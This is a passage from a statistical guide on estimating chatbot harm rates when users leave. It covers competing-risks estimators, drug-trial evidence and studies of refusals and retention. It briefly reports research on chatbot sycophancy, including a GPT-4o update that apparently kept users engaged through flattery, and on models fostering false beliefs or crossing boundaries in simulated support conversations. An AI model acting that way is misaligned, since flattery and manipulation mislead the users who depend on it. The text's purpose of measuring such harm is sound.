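Labelling a related departure as unrelated is the more dangerous error, because the analysis then treats the user as if they had left by chance. In the table below, some of version B's related departures are labelled unrelated. One column assumes that the company records each user's exposure and analyses the two types of user separately. The other assumes that the company doesn't know users' exposure and pools them all.

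| Version B's related departures | Version A | Version B, exposure recorded | Version B, exposure unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled correctly | 14.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Half labelled unrelated | 14.9% | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| All labelled unrelated | 14.9% | 14.9% | 9.5% |

When half of the related departures are mislabeled as unrelated and exposure is unknown, version B's rate falls from 23.2% to 16.6%. Of this fall, 1.9 points occur because the analysis no longer counts the mislabeled departures as bad outcomes. The other 4.7 points are bias from informative departure. The wrongly censored users are mostly high-exposure, but the pooled analysis assumes that they would have fared like the users who stayed.

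If exposure is unknown and the company mislabels more than about 62% of the related departures, version B appears safer than version A. If the company records exposure by tracking what users ask about, mislabelling can hide version B's disadvantage but never reverse it.

### Why an outside cause is not enough

Even when departures are labeled correctly, censoring them is valid only if, among users with the same recorded traits, those who leave would have faced the same risk of harm as those who stay. As these examples show, that is a separate question from what caused them to leave.

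| Why the user leaves | Did the version cause it? | Does leaving predict future harm, given the recorded traits? |
|---|---|---|
| The school term ends, and the company knows who the students are | No | Probably not |
| The user loses a job and with it the employer's account, and would have brought the resulting distress to the chatbot | No | Yes |
| Version B is slow with long documents, and the company knows who uploads them | Yes | Probably not |
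| The user quits after two alarming replies | Yes | Yes |

The job loss has an outside cause, but it removes someone from the data just as their risk rises. Suppose high-exposure users of both versions left at a rate of 0.20 a week for reasons like this. An analysis that censored them without knowing their exposure would estimate a ten-week risk of 10.9% for each version instead of the true 14.9%. The estimated difference would still be zero, but only because these versions are equally harmful. If version B halved the harm hazards, the analysis would estimate its advantage at 4.9 percentage points instead of the true 6.3.

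Version B's extra departures in the original example are the reverse case. The version causes all of them, but who leaves depends only on exposure. High-exposure users have the same harm hazard, 0.08 a week, whether they leave or stay. A company that records exposure can therefore censor these departures and correctly estimate that 14.9% of users would be harmed if nobody left. It still has to count the departures as bad outcomes if its estimand includes being driven away.

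A cancer trial shows that these labels can mislead. Cuer, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Joint modelling with competing risks of dropout for longitudinal analysis*, studied quality-of-life questionnaires from patients with advanced oesophageal cancer. They called a dropout "related" if the patient died or the cancer progressed between the last completed questionnaire and the next planned visit, whether or not the treatment caused the event, and "unrelated" otherwise. They expected the related dropouts to be the informative ones.

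Cuer and colleagues found the opposite on two of four scales, physical functioning and fatigue. A physical functioning score 10 points lower was associated with a 27% higher rate of unrelated dropout (95% confidence interval 11% to 49%), and they detected no link with related dropout. The unrelated group included everyone without a recorded death or progression, so it probably included patients who were too weak to fill in a form. The estimated quality-of-life trends were almost the same with and without the sorting, so this unexpected result mattered little in this trial. A company that labels departures "unrelated" only because it found no sign that the model caused them risks the same mistake.

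### Do a chatbot's answers make people leave?

There is evidence that a model's answers affect who stays, so a company can't assume that nearly all departures are unrelated to them. The best evidence concerns refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that a language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from another user. For example, two people sent one model exactly the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who sent nothing more, and answered the other, who continued.

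Kireyev applied this idea to two public collections of chat logs covering 15 models. The analysis used conversations whose opening message had an automated moderation score indicating at least slight risk. Kireyev compared refused and answered requests with similar wording and scores. The outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and pool had enough data for a precise estimate.

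In 7 of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 release of GPT-4, and the drops for two later GPT-4 releases were 13.4 and 9.8 points. The drop also depended on who was using the model. For the same GPT-4o release, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points in a pool selected for risky requests.

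One combination, GPT-3.5-turbo in the risky pool, showed a gain instead, of 8.2 points, although its confidence interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev traced the gain to persistent users. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the gain shrank to 1.9 points, with an interval that still included zero.

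A stricter version B could look safer than it is if people with risky questions leave after a refusal. It could also look more harmful than it is if the most determined of them stay and keep trying.

The study measures only whether a user sends the next message, not whether they abandon the service. Someone who closes a conversation after a refusal may open another one a minute later. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, but that figure doesn't show that the failure caused them. Many users in the two log collections were enthusiasts or testers, so the percentages may not apply to an ordinary consumer product.

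Refusals are usually easy to notice, but other unwanted behaviour can please users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions.

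The pattern changed for some harms when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted on the chatbot's advice, or adopted its judgements, against their own values. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs they looked for in these cases often included regret, so the low ratings partly result from how the cases were defined.

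Ratings are only indirect evidence about departures, since few people rate their conversations and a satisfied user can still leave. They do suggest that harms people recognise may drive them away, while harms they don't recognise may keep them on the service, as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update appears to have done. A company should therefore sort departures separately for each category of harm. Version B could seem to reduce one category because it loses users and to increase another because it keeps them, and a combined rate could mix the two.

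### The students who stayed despite faulty answers

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* appears to show that faulty answers keep people on a service. In its hazard model, unintended or inconsistent answers had a hazard ratio of 0.01 for leaving. Taken literally, this ratio means that a student whose count of such answers was one standard deviation higher stopped using ChatGPT at one hundredth of the rate. The researchers suggest that students stayed to correct the errors and became more involved as a result.

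A simpler explanation is that students who stayed longer had time to encounter more faults. Suppose every student gets one faulty answer a week, and the faults have no effect on anyone. A student who stays for 5 weeks gets 5 faulty answers, and one who stays for 40 weeks gets 40. If a statistical model predicts how long students stayed from their total faults, faults will appear to protect strongly against leaving. The study used counts of messages rather than proportions, and its hazard model had one observation per student. It doesn't explain how it combined the weekly counts into a single figure for each student. Adding them up would introduce this bias, while averaging them by week would largely avoid it.

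The other results fit the simpler explanation that students who stayed longer did more of everything. Job applications, multiple-choice questions, coding and emails all had hazard ratios between 0.01 and 0.03 too. The model also estimated 23 effects from 36 students, which is far too few for stable estimates.

A second analysis in the same study suggests the opposite, because students sent fewer messages in the week after one with more faulty answers. But this analysis covers only the weeks between a student's first and last message, so it measures slower use among people who had not yet left. The drop could also reflect a busy week of debugging followed by a quiet one. The study therefore doesn't establish whether faulty answers make people leave or stay. A company could test this by counting the faults in each user's first two weeks and then following everyone still active at the end of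 that period. All of these users would have had the same amount of time to encounter faults, but heavy users would still encounter more, so the analysis would have to adjust for volume of use.

### Where a company can find the reasons

Exit surveys work best when someone cancels a subscription or deletes an account, because the company can ask at that moment why they are leaving. A user who just stops opening the app never sees the question, and people in distress may be especially unlikely to answer. Lu and colleagues recommend more detailed trial forms that record when and why each patient stopped, for example whether a drug was toxic or ineffective. A chat company could offer similarly specific answers, such as "it refused my request" or "its replies worried me", which are easier to classify than "no longer useful".

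A user's last messages are available even when the user ignores a survey. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) tested 25 automated systems on short messages to telephone companies' chatbots. The best had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Real traffic would be harder, because participants wrote the test messages for the exercise, the average length was 8.4 words, and 39% of the test cases expressed an intention to leave. If a system with 94% precision and 94% recall on this test kept the same error rates where only 1% of messages announced a departure, about four in five of its alerts would be false.

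These systems also detect plans to leave but not the reasons for them. The test counted a complaint as a negative case if the user did not state a plan to leave, although an angry complaint just before a silent departure is valuable evidence about the cause. A company would need to train and test a classifier to identify reasons for leaving, and apply it only to the final conversations of people who had left. The people who check its labels should not know which version each user had, as in the asthma trial, although the style of the replies may reveal it.

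Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, because the logs already contain it. A company might label a departure as related to the model if it comes within a day of a refusal or a flagged answer. Many departures will meet this test by coincidence. If 5% of responses are refusals, about 5% of departures will follow one even if refusals have no effect. People who receive refusals also differ from other users. For one model in Kireyev's study, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. Among comparable requests, the gap was only 3 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Timing can help estimate how many departures refusals cause, but it is weak evidence about why any one person left.

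Ban records give an exact date and usually a reason, but they don't show whether the user's requests or the version's answers led to the ban. Banned users are also rarely a random sample of a company's users.

Random assignment provides a check on all these labels because it shows how many more people leave one version than the other, without anyone having to give a reason. In the two-type example, the share of users who leave unharmed within ten weeks is 9.8 points higher with version B. Since the versions are equally harmful, version B must have caused at least that difference. Correct labels would mark 12.9% of version B's users as related departures, which is more than 9.8% because some of those users would have left version A anyway for outside reasons. If the company's labels add up to only 4%, the company has missed more than half of the departures that version B caused.

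## Estimate the risk of a first harm

The total effect is the difference between two versions in the cumulative incidence of harm. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know only the date and type of each user's first event, not why users left. The analyst sets the start and end of the study period, records what happened first to each user, estimates the hazards of harm and of departure, and combines them into a risk of harm.

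### From chat logs to event times

Both arms need the same definition of time zero. A user's first message after assignment works well if users cannot tell which version they have until it replies. A later starting point, such as the first risky question, would let the version influence who enters the comparison. The horizon, for example ten weeks, must also be the same, because an arm followed for longer accumulates more harms.

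Each user then gets a date and one of three codes:

- **Harm:** the user received a harmful output before leaving.
- **Departure:** the user left without having received one.
- **Censored:** the record ended while the user was active and unharmed, usually because the user joined late and the test closed.

A user's first harmful answer counts as a harm even if the user quits the same day. Any later harms to the same user need a different analysis.

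If the company defines a departure as four weeks without a message, it cannot tell on the closing date whether a user who last wrote ten days earlier has left. It can solve this by collecting logs for four more weeks and dating each departure to the user's last message.

### Four estimators and ten users

Suppose ten users start on the same version. Three leave, on days 1, 3 and 6. Three are harmed, on days 2, 4 and 7. One user's record is cut off on day 5, and three users are still active and unharmed after day 7. What is the risk of a first harm within seven days?

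The incidence proportion is the number of harmed users divided by the number who started, or 3/10 = 30%. It treats departures correctly, since the service cannot harm a user who has left. But it counts the user whose record stopped on day 5 as unharmed through day 7, so it tends to be too low when records are censored.

The incidence density divides harms by active time. The ten users were active for 49 days in total, which gives 3/49, or 0.061 harms per active day. This estimates the hazard, on the assumption that the hazard is constant. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, describe two ways to turn it into a risk. One ignores departures:

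1 − exp(−0.061 × 7) = 34.9%

The other also uses the departure rate, which here is 3/49 as well:

harm rate / (harm rate + departure rate) × [1 − exp(−7 × (harm rate + departure rate))] = 28.8%

The Kaplan-Meier estimator multiplies together the chances of escaping harm on each day. One of nine active users was harmed on day 2, one of seven on day 4, and one of four on day 7. One minus Kaplan-Meier is therefore

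1 − (8/9 × 6/7 × 3/4) = 42.9%

This calculation censors the users who left, which treats them as if they could still be harmed at the same rate as those who stayed. In effect, it adds each departed user's share of the arm to the remaining users' shares, so the single harm on day 7 counts for 19% of the arm instead of 10%.

Allignol, Beyersmann and Schmoor (2016), in *Statistical issues in the analysis of adverse events in time-to-event data*, explain why the result overestimates the share of people harmed. One minus Kaplan-Meier heads towards 100% over time, but the true share cannot reach 100% if some people leave before being harmed. In the example, the method gives 42.9% for harm and 37.0% for departures. These add up to 79.9%, but the estimated share of users with either event is only 64%.

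The Aalen-Johansen estimator avoids this problem by using both kinds of event:

risk of harm by day t = sum, over days u up to t, of [chance of neither event before day u] × [harms on day u / users active just before the day-u event]

| Day | Event | Active users | Chance of neither event so far | Added to the risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Departure | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Harm | 9 | 90% | 90% × 1/9 = 10% |
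| 3 | Departure | 8 | 80% | 0 |
| 4 | Harm | 7 | 70% | 70% × 1/7 = 10% |
| 5 | Record cut off | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 6 | Departure | 5 | 60% | 0 |
| 7 | Harm | 4 | 48% | 48% × 1/4 = 12% |

The estimated risk of a first harm is 32%. The user whose record was cut off on day 5 represented 10% of the arm. The estimator divides that share equally among the five users still active, so each then represents 12%. It does not redistribute the shares of users who left. The shares for departures also total 32%, and 36% of the arm is still active and unharmed, so the three figures add up to 100%.

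| Estimator | Result | Allows for censored records | Allows for departures | Assumes constant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 30% | No | Yes | No |
| Incidence density, ignoring departures | 34.9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incidence density, with departures | 28.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 42.9% | Yes | No | No |
| Aalen-Johansen | 32% | Yes | Yes | No |

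The Aalen-Johansen estimator still assumes that censoring is independent of both events, an assumption that may fail if users who joined in the last weeks differ from earlier ones.

When no records are censored before the horizon, the incidence proportion and the Aalen-Johansen estimate are identical. Allignol and colleagues illustrate the effect of censoring with data on 200 cancer-trial patients followed for two years, of whom 54 (27%) had an adverse event. When they cut the records off at random times between 6 and 24 months, the incidence proportion fell to 23%, while the Aalen-Johansen estimate was 26%. A company that can wait until every user has had ten full weeks can therefore divide harmed users by all users. If it enrols users continuously and wants an answer early, it needs the Aalen-Johansen estimator.

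### How large the errors were in drug trials

The SAVVY project, a collaboration between universities and drug companies, measured how much the choice of estimator matters in real data. Ten organisations contributed 17 randomised trials with 186 types of adverse event. Each trial had between 200 and 7,171 patients, and 12 were cancer trials.

SAVVY counted death before the adverse event as a competing event. It also counted any event that prevented the adverse event from being recorded and that a patient would see as part of the disease or its treatment. These included stopping treatment, withdrawing consent, and being lost to follow-up for reasons possibly related to the disease or to safety. For a chat service, the equivalents would be deleting an account, cancelling a subscription, or no longer using the service.

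*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues, 2020) divided each estimate by the Aalen-Johansen estimate. A value of 1 in the table means the two agreed on average. The last column shows the same ratio for the relative risk, which is the risk in the new-treatment arm divided by the risk in the control arm.

| Estimator | New-treatment arm | Control arm | Relative risk |
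|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Incidence density, ignoring competing events | 1.82 | 2.42 | 0.73 |
| Incidence density, with competing events | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 1.19 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| Aalen-Johansen, with death as the only competing event | 1.15 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

One minus Kaplan-Meier overestimated the risk in both arms. The overestimate was larger in the control arms, where competing events were more common, so the relative risk came out too low. In a chat comparison, the overestimate would be larger for whichever version loses more users.

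The last row shows that a good estimator does not make up for a narrow definition of a competing event. A company would make a similar mistake if it counted only deleted accounts as departures and censored everyone who stopped using the model without deleting their account.

Some errors are much larger than average. Stegherr and colleagues reported one case in which 3 of 274 patients had the adverse event, an incidence proportion of 1.1%. The Aalen-Johansen estimate was 3.7%, and one minus Kaplan-Meier was 20.8%. Of the other patients, 197 died or had another competing event first. All of these estimates are very uncertain because there were only three adverse events, and estimates for most rare harms in a chat comparison will be too.

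The errors also changed conclusions. Rufibach and colleagues sorted the relative risks into four categories, from "no effect" to "major", adapted from the rules of a German health agency. Using one minus Kaplan-Meier instead of Aalen-Johansen changed the category for 40 of 155 types of adverse event, and in 32 of those cases the effect looked weaker. Eight types moved from "major" to "no effect". Using the incidence proportion changed the category for 17 of 156 types.

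The incidence proportion did well on average partly because most of these trials were finished cancer trials, in which competing events tended to come early and censoring late. The timing can be very different in a live test that is still enrolling users. In another of Stegherr and colleagues' cases, 63% of 752 patients were censored, and the incidence proportion was 5.9%, while the Aalen-Johansen estimate was 10.9%.

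SAVVY recommends the Aalen-Johansen estimator for risks, and hazard ratios for both the adverse event and the competing events. The hazard ratios should come from Cox regression, which assumes that the ratio between the arms is constant but lets the hazards change over time. The ratio of incidence densities was a poor substitute because it averaged about 20% below the Cox ratio for adverse events.

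In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) checked six sets of official drug safety guidelines and found that none addressed competing events. The project's R package, savvyr, is free to use.

### When a correct estimate favours the worse service

In the two-type example, a correct cumulative incidence favoured the version that drove people away. The same can happen even when all users are alike. Suppose that they are, and that both versions have a harm hazard of 0.02 a week. Users leave version A at a rate of 0.05 a week and version B at 0.15. With constant hazards, the cumulative incidence of harm after ten weeks is

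0.02 / (0.02 + departure hazard) × [1 − exp(−10 × (0.02 + departure hazard))]

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hazard per week | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Departure hazard per week | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Harmed within ten weeks | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Left unharmed within ten weeks | 36.0% | 72.1% |
| Still active and unharmed | 49.7% | 18.3% |

Version B harms a third fewer people, but it is no safer to use in any given week. A larger sample would only make the misleading result more precise. Version B could even be more dangerous while people use it and still harm fewer of them. If its harm hazard were 0.03 a week, 50% higher than version A's, its cumulative incidence would be 13.9%, still below version A's 14.4%. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains that the probability of an event depends on the hazards of all the competing events, so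 a higher hazard does not always mean a higher probability.

The problem remains when harms are rare. If both harm hazards were a hundred times lower, the ten-week risks would be 0.157% and 0.104%, and version B would still look about a third safer. The problem depends on how common departures are and how much they differ between versions. They may differ because of a deliberate safety measure, as Kireyev describes safety training as trading user retention for less harm.

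Allignol and colleagues describe the reverse case in medicine. A treatment that prevents deaths without changing the hazard of an adverse event will increase the share of patients who have the event, because more of them live long enough to have it. In their experience this rarely matters much, since similar hazards usually lead to similar risks. The SAVVY trials give some reason to doubt that, because the relative risk and the Cox hazard ratio fell into different evidence categories for 30 of 94 types of adverse event. Some of those disagreements are probably due to chance, but Rufibach and colleagues think the main reason is that the hazard ratio leaves out the competing events. Departures from a chat service could easily be more common than competing events are in many trials, so there is more reason to check the risks as well as the hazards there.

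### Report both hazards and both risks

A company can detect this problem by publishing comparisons of the hazard and cumulative incidence of both harm and departure. In the table above, the two versions have equal harm hazards but unequal departure hazards, so version B's advantage comes from the difference in departures. The cumulative incidences show how many people each version harmed and how many it lost, which the hazards alone do not.

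To estimate the harm hazard, an analyst can censor users when they leave, which correctly removes them from the count of people at risk. One minus Kaplan-Meier censors them in the same way, but it overestimates the risk of harm because it converts the harm hazard into a risk without using the departure hazard. Allignol and colleagues report that this use of censoring has caused confusion.

The harm hazards are a reliable guide in this example only because all users are alike. In the two-type example, the harm hazard for the whole arm starts at 0.020 a week under both versions. By the end of week 10, it falls to 0.013 under version A and 0.006 under version B as the mix of users changes. A Cox regression would therefore wrongly favour version B.

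Plotting the hazards week by week can help reveal selective departure, which would produce a gap between the versions that is absent at first and then grows. However, a version that becomes safer as it learns about its users would produce the same pattern. If the company has recorded exposure, it can tell the two explanations apart by comparing the versions' hazards separately for high-exposure and low-exposure users.

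The same distinction applies to the SAVVY results. SAVVY calls any deviation from the Aalen-Johansen estimate a bias, which is correct for the total effect. For a company that wants to know the risk if nobody left, one minus Kaplan-Meier can be the right tool. It correctly gives 18.1% for both versions in the constant-hazard example. It fails in the two-type example if exposure is unrecorded, because departure is then informative.

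### Why the Fine-Gray model mixes harm with departure

Many medical researchers analyse competing events with a regression model that Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999. It uses the subdistribution hazard, which is the rate of first harms among everyone not yet harmed, including people who have already left.

In the ten-user example, the subdistribution hazard on day 2 is 1/10, because the user who left on day 1 still counts as at risk. On day 4 it is 1/9. On day 7, four users are active and three have left, but the two who left before day 5 count as only 5/6 of a user each. This adjustment allows for the chance that their records would have been cut off on day 5, as happened to one of the six users then active. The day-7 hazard is therefore 1/6.67, or 15%, and the risk of harm is

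1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 0.85) = 32%

This matches the Aalen-Johansen estimate. The model is attractive mainly because the subdistribution hazard converts directly into cumulative incidence, without a separate departure hazard.

The drawback of the subdistribution hazard is that it also depends on how many users leave. Users who leave before being harmed stay in the risk set even though they can no longer be harmed, so a version that drives users away lowers its own subdistribution hazard. In the constant-hazard example, the subdistribution hazard starts at 0.020 a week for both versions. By week 10 it is 0.012 for version A and 0.004 for version B. A Fine-Gray model would give a single ratio of about 0.66, which a reader could easily take to mean that version B's answers are a third less harmful.

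Paul Allison of the statistics training company Statistical Horizons demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated cases. One trait affected only event A, and a second, correlated trait affected only event B, so the second trait's true effect on event A was zero. Cox regression that censored event B estimated that effect at −0.009 on the log scale. The Fine-Gray model estimated −0.214, which corresponds to a 19% lower hazard and was highly statistically significant.

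Allison then added an unrecorded trait that affected both events. A company that has not measured exposure is in the same position. Both methods now gave wrong answers, with Cox regression estimating the effect on event A as −0.067 and the Fine-Gray model estimating it as −0.185. Changing the regression model does not solve informative departure, and Allison recommends recording the shared risk factors and including them in a Cox model.

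The two ratios can also behave differently over time. *Rare Event Approximation Between Subdistribution Hazard Ratio and Cause-specific Hazard Ratio* (2024) gives hypothetical examples in which the ordinary hazard ratio stays at 0.2 while the subdistribution ratio rises in one case and falls in the other.

The Fine-Gray model is still useful for prediction. A support team might use it to estimate which new users are most likely to be harmed before they leave, and including the chance of leaving makes sense there. The model is a poor choice for deciding whether one version's answers are safer than another's.

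### Survival analyses of scripted conversations

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to apply survival analysis to how long language models behave well in a conversation. In these studies, the experimenter sets the maximum length and no user can leave, so conversations are censored only at the end. The incidence proportion, the Aalen-Johansen estimate and one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate are therefore equal at the final turn.

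Of these studies, *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison of user harm. It used 50 profiles of simulated patients, who talked to three models for up to 20 turns. A conversation ended when the model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine or by endorsing self-harm. Some patients followed a fixed script, while others adapted to the model's replies and targeted its weaknesses. Violation rates were similar, but the average time to a violation was 9.21 turns with the scripted patients and 4.64 with the adaptive ones.

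The timing of a violation matters more when users can leave. If a tenth of the remaining users quit after every turn, 66% would still be present for a violation on turn 5, but only 43% for one on turn 9. Two versions that look equally safe in a 20-turn test could therefore harm different numbers of people.

The length of a test also affects what it finds. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested mental-health support in a Chinese context. Most models committed most of their violations after the first turn, so a one-turn test would have missed them. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used ten turns to evaluate a safety training method for models that handle both images and text. It plotted Kaplan-Meier curves of the first unsafe reply, and the trained models stayed safe for more turns than the originals. The curves don't show whether the difference would last beyond turn ten.

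Two larger studies suggest that a constant hazard is a poor assumption for conversations. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* gave models 20 chances to take a small immediate reward instead of waiting for a larger one. Some models had a nearly flat hazard of giving in, some had an early spike, and others had one peak early and another late. An incidence density would reduce each of these patterns to a single rate. The researchers caution that their setting does not represent real deployment.

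*Time-To-Inconsistency* examined how long nine models kept to a correct answer under eight rounds of pressure. Abrupt changes between one prompt and the next raised the risk of failure, but the size of this effect varied across rounds, which violates Cox regression's main assumption that effects stay constant over time. The hazard ratio between two chatbot versions could also change over time, and a single estimate could hide that change.

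The study also reports that a larger total change over a conversation protects models from failure. Like the apparent benefit of faulty answers to students, this finding is doubtful because longer conversations have more time to build up a large total. The researchers checked the result with a second statistical model that used one summary per conversation, but this check has the same flaw if those summaries cover only the rounds before a failure. The paper also treats conversations with the largest totals as high-risk and reports a median of 4.2 rounds before failure for them, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

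Fixed-length tests can still help interpret a live comparison. If version B harms fewer live users than version A but fails just as often per turn with the same scripted users, it becomes more likely that users leaving explains B's advantage. This evidence is only suggestive, because scripted users may not ask what the users who left would have asked.

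## Count repeated and unrecorded harms

When a user leaves after a recorded first harm, the departure distorts a count of all harms but not the first-harm analysis. Companies still have good reason to count repeats, because someone who gets dangerous advice every week is worse off than someone who gets it once, and a first-harm analysis scores them the same. Ito and Lee, in *Nonparametric Method for Analyzing Recurrence of Adverse Events in Randomized Clinical Trials*, give an example from a drug trial with 257 patients on one treatment and 259 on the other. In the two groups, 67.7% and 69.5% of patients had at least one gastrointestinal problem, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the first group had 487 such problems and the second had 618, and a test on the full counts gave a p-value of 0.041. Ito and Lee tested several kinds of side effect without correcting for the number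 of tests, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. Departures probably didn't cause it, since patients stopped treatment at similar rates in both groups, but a chat company can't assume that users will leave both versions of its model at similar rates.

### When each harm may drive the user away

Suppose that all users of a version are alike. While active, each meets harms at a rate of r per week, and each harm makes the user leave at once with probability q. Nobody leaves for any other reason. Harms that end a user's activity then come at a rate of qr, so the chance that a user is still active at time t is exp(−qrt). Multiplying this chance by r gives the expected rate of harms per assigned user at time t, and adding that up over T weeks gives

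harms per assigned user = ∫₀ᵀ r × exp(−qrt) dt = [1 − exp(−qrT)] / q

Let r = 0.1 and q = 0.1 for version A, and r = 0.2 and q = 0.9 for version B.

| After ten weeks | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per active week | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Harms per assigned user | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Users with at least one harm | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| Users still active | 90.5% | 16.5% |
| Average active weeks per user | 9.5 | 4.6 |

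Version B causes twice as many harms per active week, but its users experience slightly fewer harms in total because most of them leave after the first one. Comparing the risk of a first harm still shows that B is more harmful, since nobody in this example leaves before being harmed.

The ranking also depends on the length of the test. After four weeks, the counts are 0.39 for version A and 0.57 for version B, so B looks worse. After 20 weeks, they are 1.81 and 1.08, so B looks much better. In the long run, the count approaches 1/q, which is 10 for version A and 1.1 for version B, and r no longer matters. A very long test would therefore measure how many harms users tolerate before they leave rather than how often the version harms them.

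Nishikawa and colleagues propose an estimator that would expose this problem. It gives the share of patients who have a side effect at least once and then drop out. In the example, 9.5% of version A's users and 83.5% of version B's are harmed and then leave.

### Estimate the mean number of harms

Statisticians call a departure of this kind a terminal event, because no further harms can follow it. Ghosh and Lin (2002), in *Marginal regression models for recurrent and terminal events*, model the mean cumulative count, which is the expected number of events per person by a given time when a terminal event can stop them. Cortese and Scheike (2026), in *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events*, write this mean as an integral over time. In daily or weekly steps, it becomes

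mean count = sum over weeks of [share of users who have not left] × [harms per active user]

The calculation resembles the Aalen-Johansen estimator, except that users stay in the calculation after they are harmed. Suppose 100 users start. Fifteen leave at the end of week 1, and 17 leave at the end of week 2. The records of another 18 also stop at the end of week 2 because those users joined late.

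| Week | Active users | Harms | Harms per active user | Share who have not left | Added to the mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.200 |
| 2 | 85 | 17 | 0.20 | 85% | 0.170 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 68% | 0.136 |

The estimate is 0.51 harms per assigned user. Dividing the 47 recorded harms by 100 users gives 0.47, which is too low because it counts the late joiners as unharmed in week 3. Adding the weekly rates without the shares gives 0.60. That would be the count if nobody left, assuming the users who left would have experienced harms at the same rate as the others.

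Like the Aalen-Johansen estimator, the method assumes independent censoring, but it needs no assumption about how one harm relates to the next or how harms relate to departures. This is useful for a chat service, because one bad conversation may contain several harmful answers. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* points out that the confidence intervals Ghosh and colleagues developed allow for such clusters. An interval that treats every harm as independent would usually be too narrow. The company also has to decide beforehand whether to count five harmful answers in one conversation as five harms or one, since the choice can change which version looks worse.

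Ghosh and Lin's regression model adds the assumption that the ratio of the two mean counts stays constant over time. In the example with r and q, version B's mean count starts at almost twice version A's and ends slightly below A's. A single ratio would hide that reversal, so plotting both mean counts is safer.

Like first-harm risks, the count should be reported with departure figures, and Ghosh and Lin recommend analysing the two together. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which everyone on one treatment has the terminal event soon after starting, so that group has no repeated events.

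### Divide the harms by active time

The rate while active, counting every harm, corrects for the shorter stay of version B's users. In the example with r and q, it recovers the true rates of 0.10 and 0.20 harms a week. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (Fang, Zhao and Li, 2026) distinguishes the medical equivalent, events per unit of time alive, from a measure that calculates a rate for each patient and averages them. The average gives every person equal weight, but it works badly when harms cause departures. A user who is harmed one minute after starting and leaves at once has a rate of 10,080 harms a week. In the example, such users make the average infinite for both versions.

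Even the better measure, the rate per year alive, can mislead if the harm rate changes over time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events*, simulated trials in which patients had two events a year at first, and the rate rose by about 65% every 1.2 years. In one scenario, the treatment halved the hazard of death but had no effect on the event rate. The rate per year alive still differed substantially between the groups, because the treated patients lived through more of the later years, when events were more frequent.

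The same could happen if a chatbot becomes less reliable as its history with a user grows. Suppose that users of either version experience 0.1 harms a week in the first five weeks and 0.2 a week in the next five. If users leave version A at a rate of 0.05 a week and version B at 0.15, the average number of harms per active week is 0.144 for A and 0.132 for B. Version B looks 8% safer only because fewer of its users reach the later weeks. Comparing the versions week by week would show no difference.

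Reading harms per active week as a rate that applies to every user at all times also assumes that earlier events don't change the risk of later ones, a requirement Allignol and colleagues point out. But a harmful answer that remains in the conversation could easily influence the next answer, and a user who has had one bad experience may ask different questions.

### Harm rates fall when susceptible users leave

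Comparing the versions week by week is not enough when users differ in risk. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes a group of patients with constant death hazards, 0.5 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. As the high-risk patients die, the hazard for the whole group falls from 0.3 towards 0.1.

Departures from a chat service have the same effect, as the first-harm hazards in the two-type example showed. When the analysis counts every harm, users remain in it after their first, so harms no longer shrink the high-exposure group. Both types of user leave version A at the same rate, so its harm rate stays at 0.020 a week. Version B's rate also starts at 0.020, but it falls to 0.007 by the end of week 10 because the high-exposure share of its active users drops from 20% to 2%.

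| Two-type example after ten weeks | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per assigned user | 0.157 | 0.082 |
| Harms per 100 active weeks | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Harm rate among users active at the end, per week | 0.020 | 0.007 |

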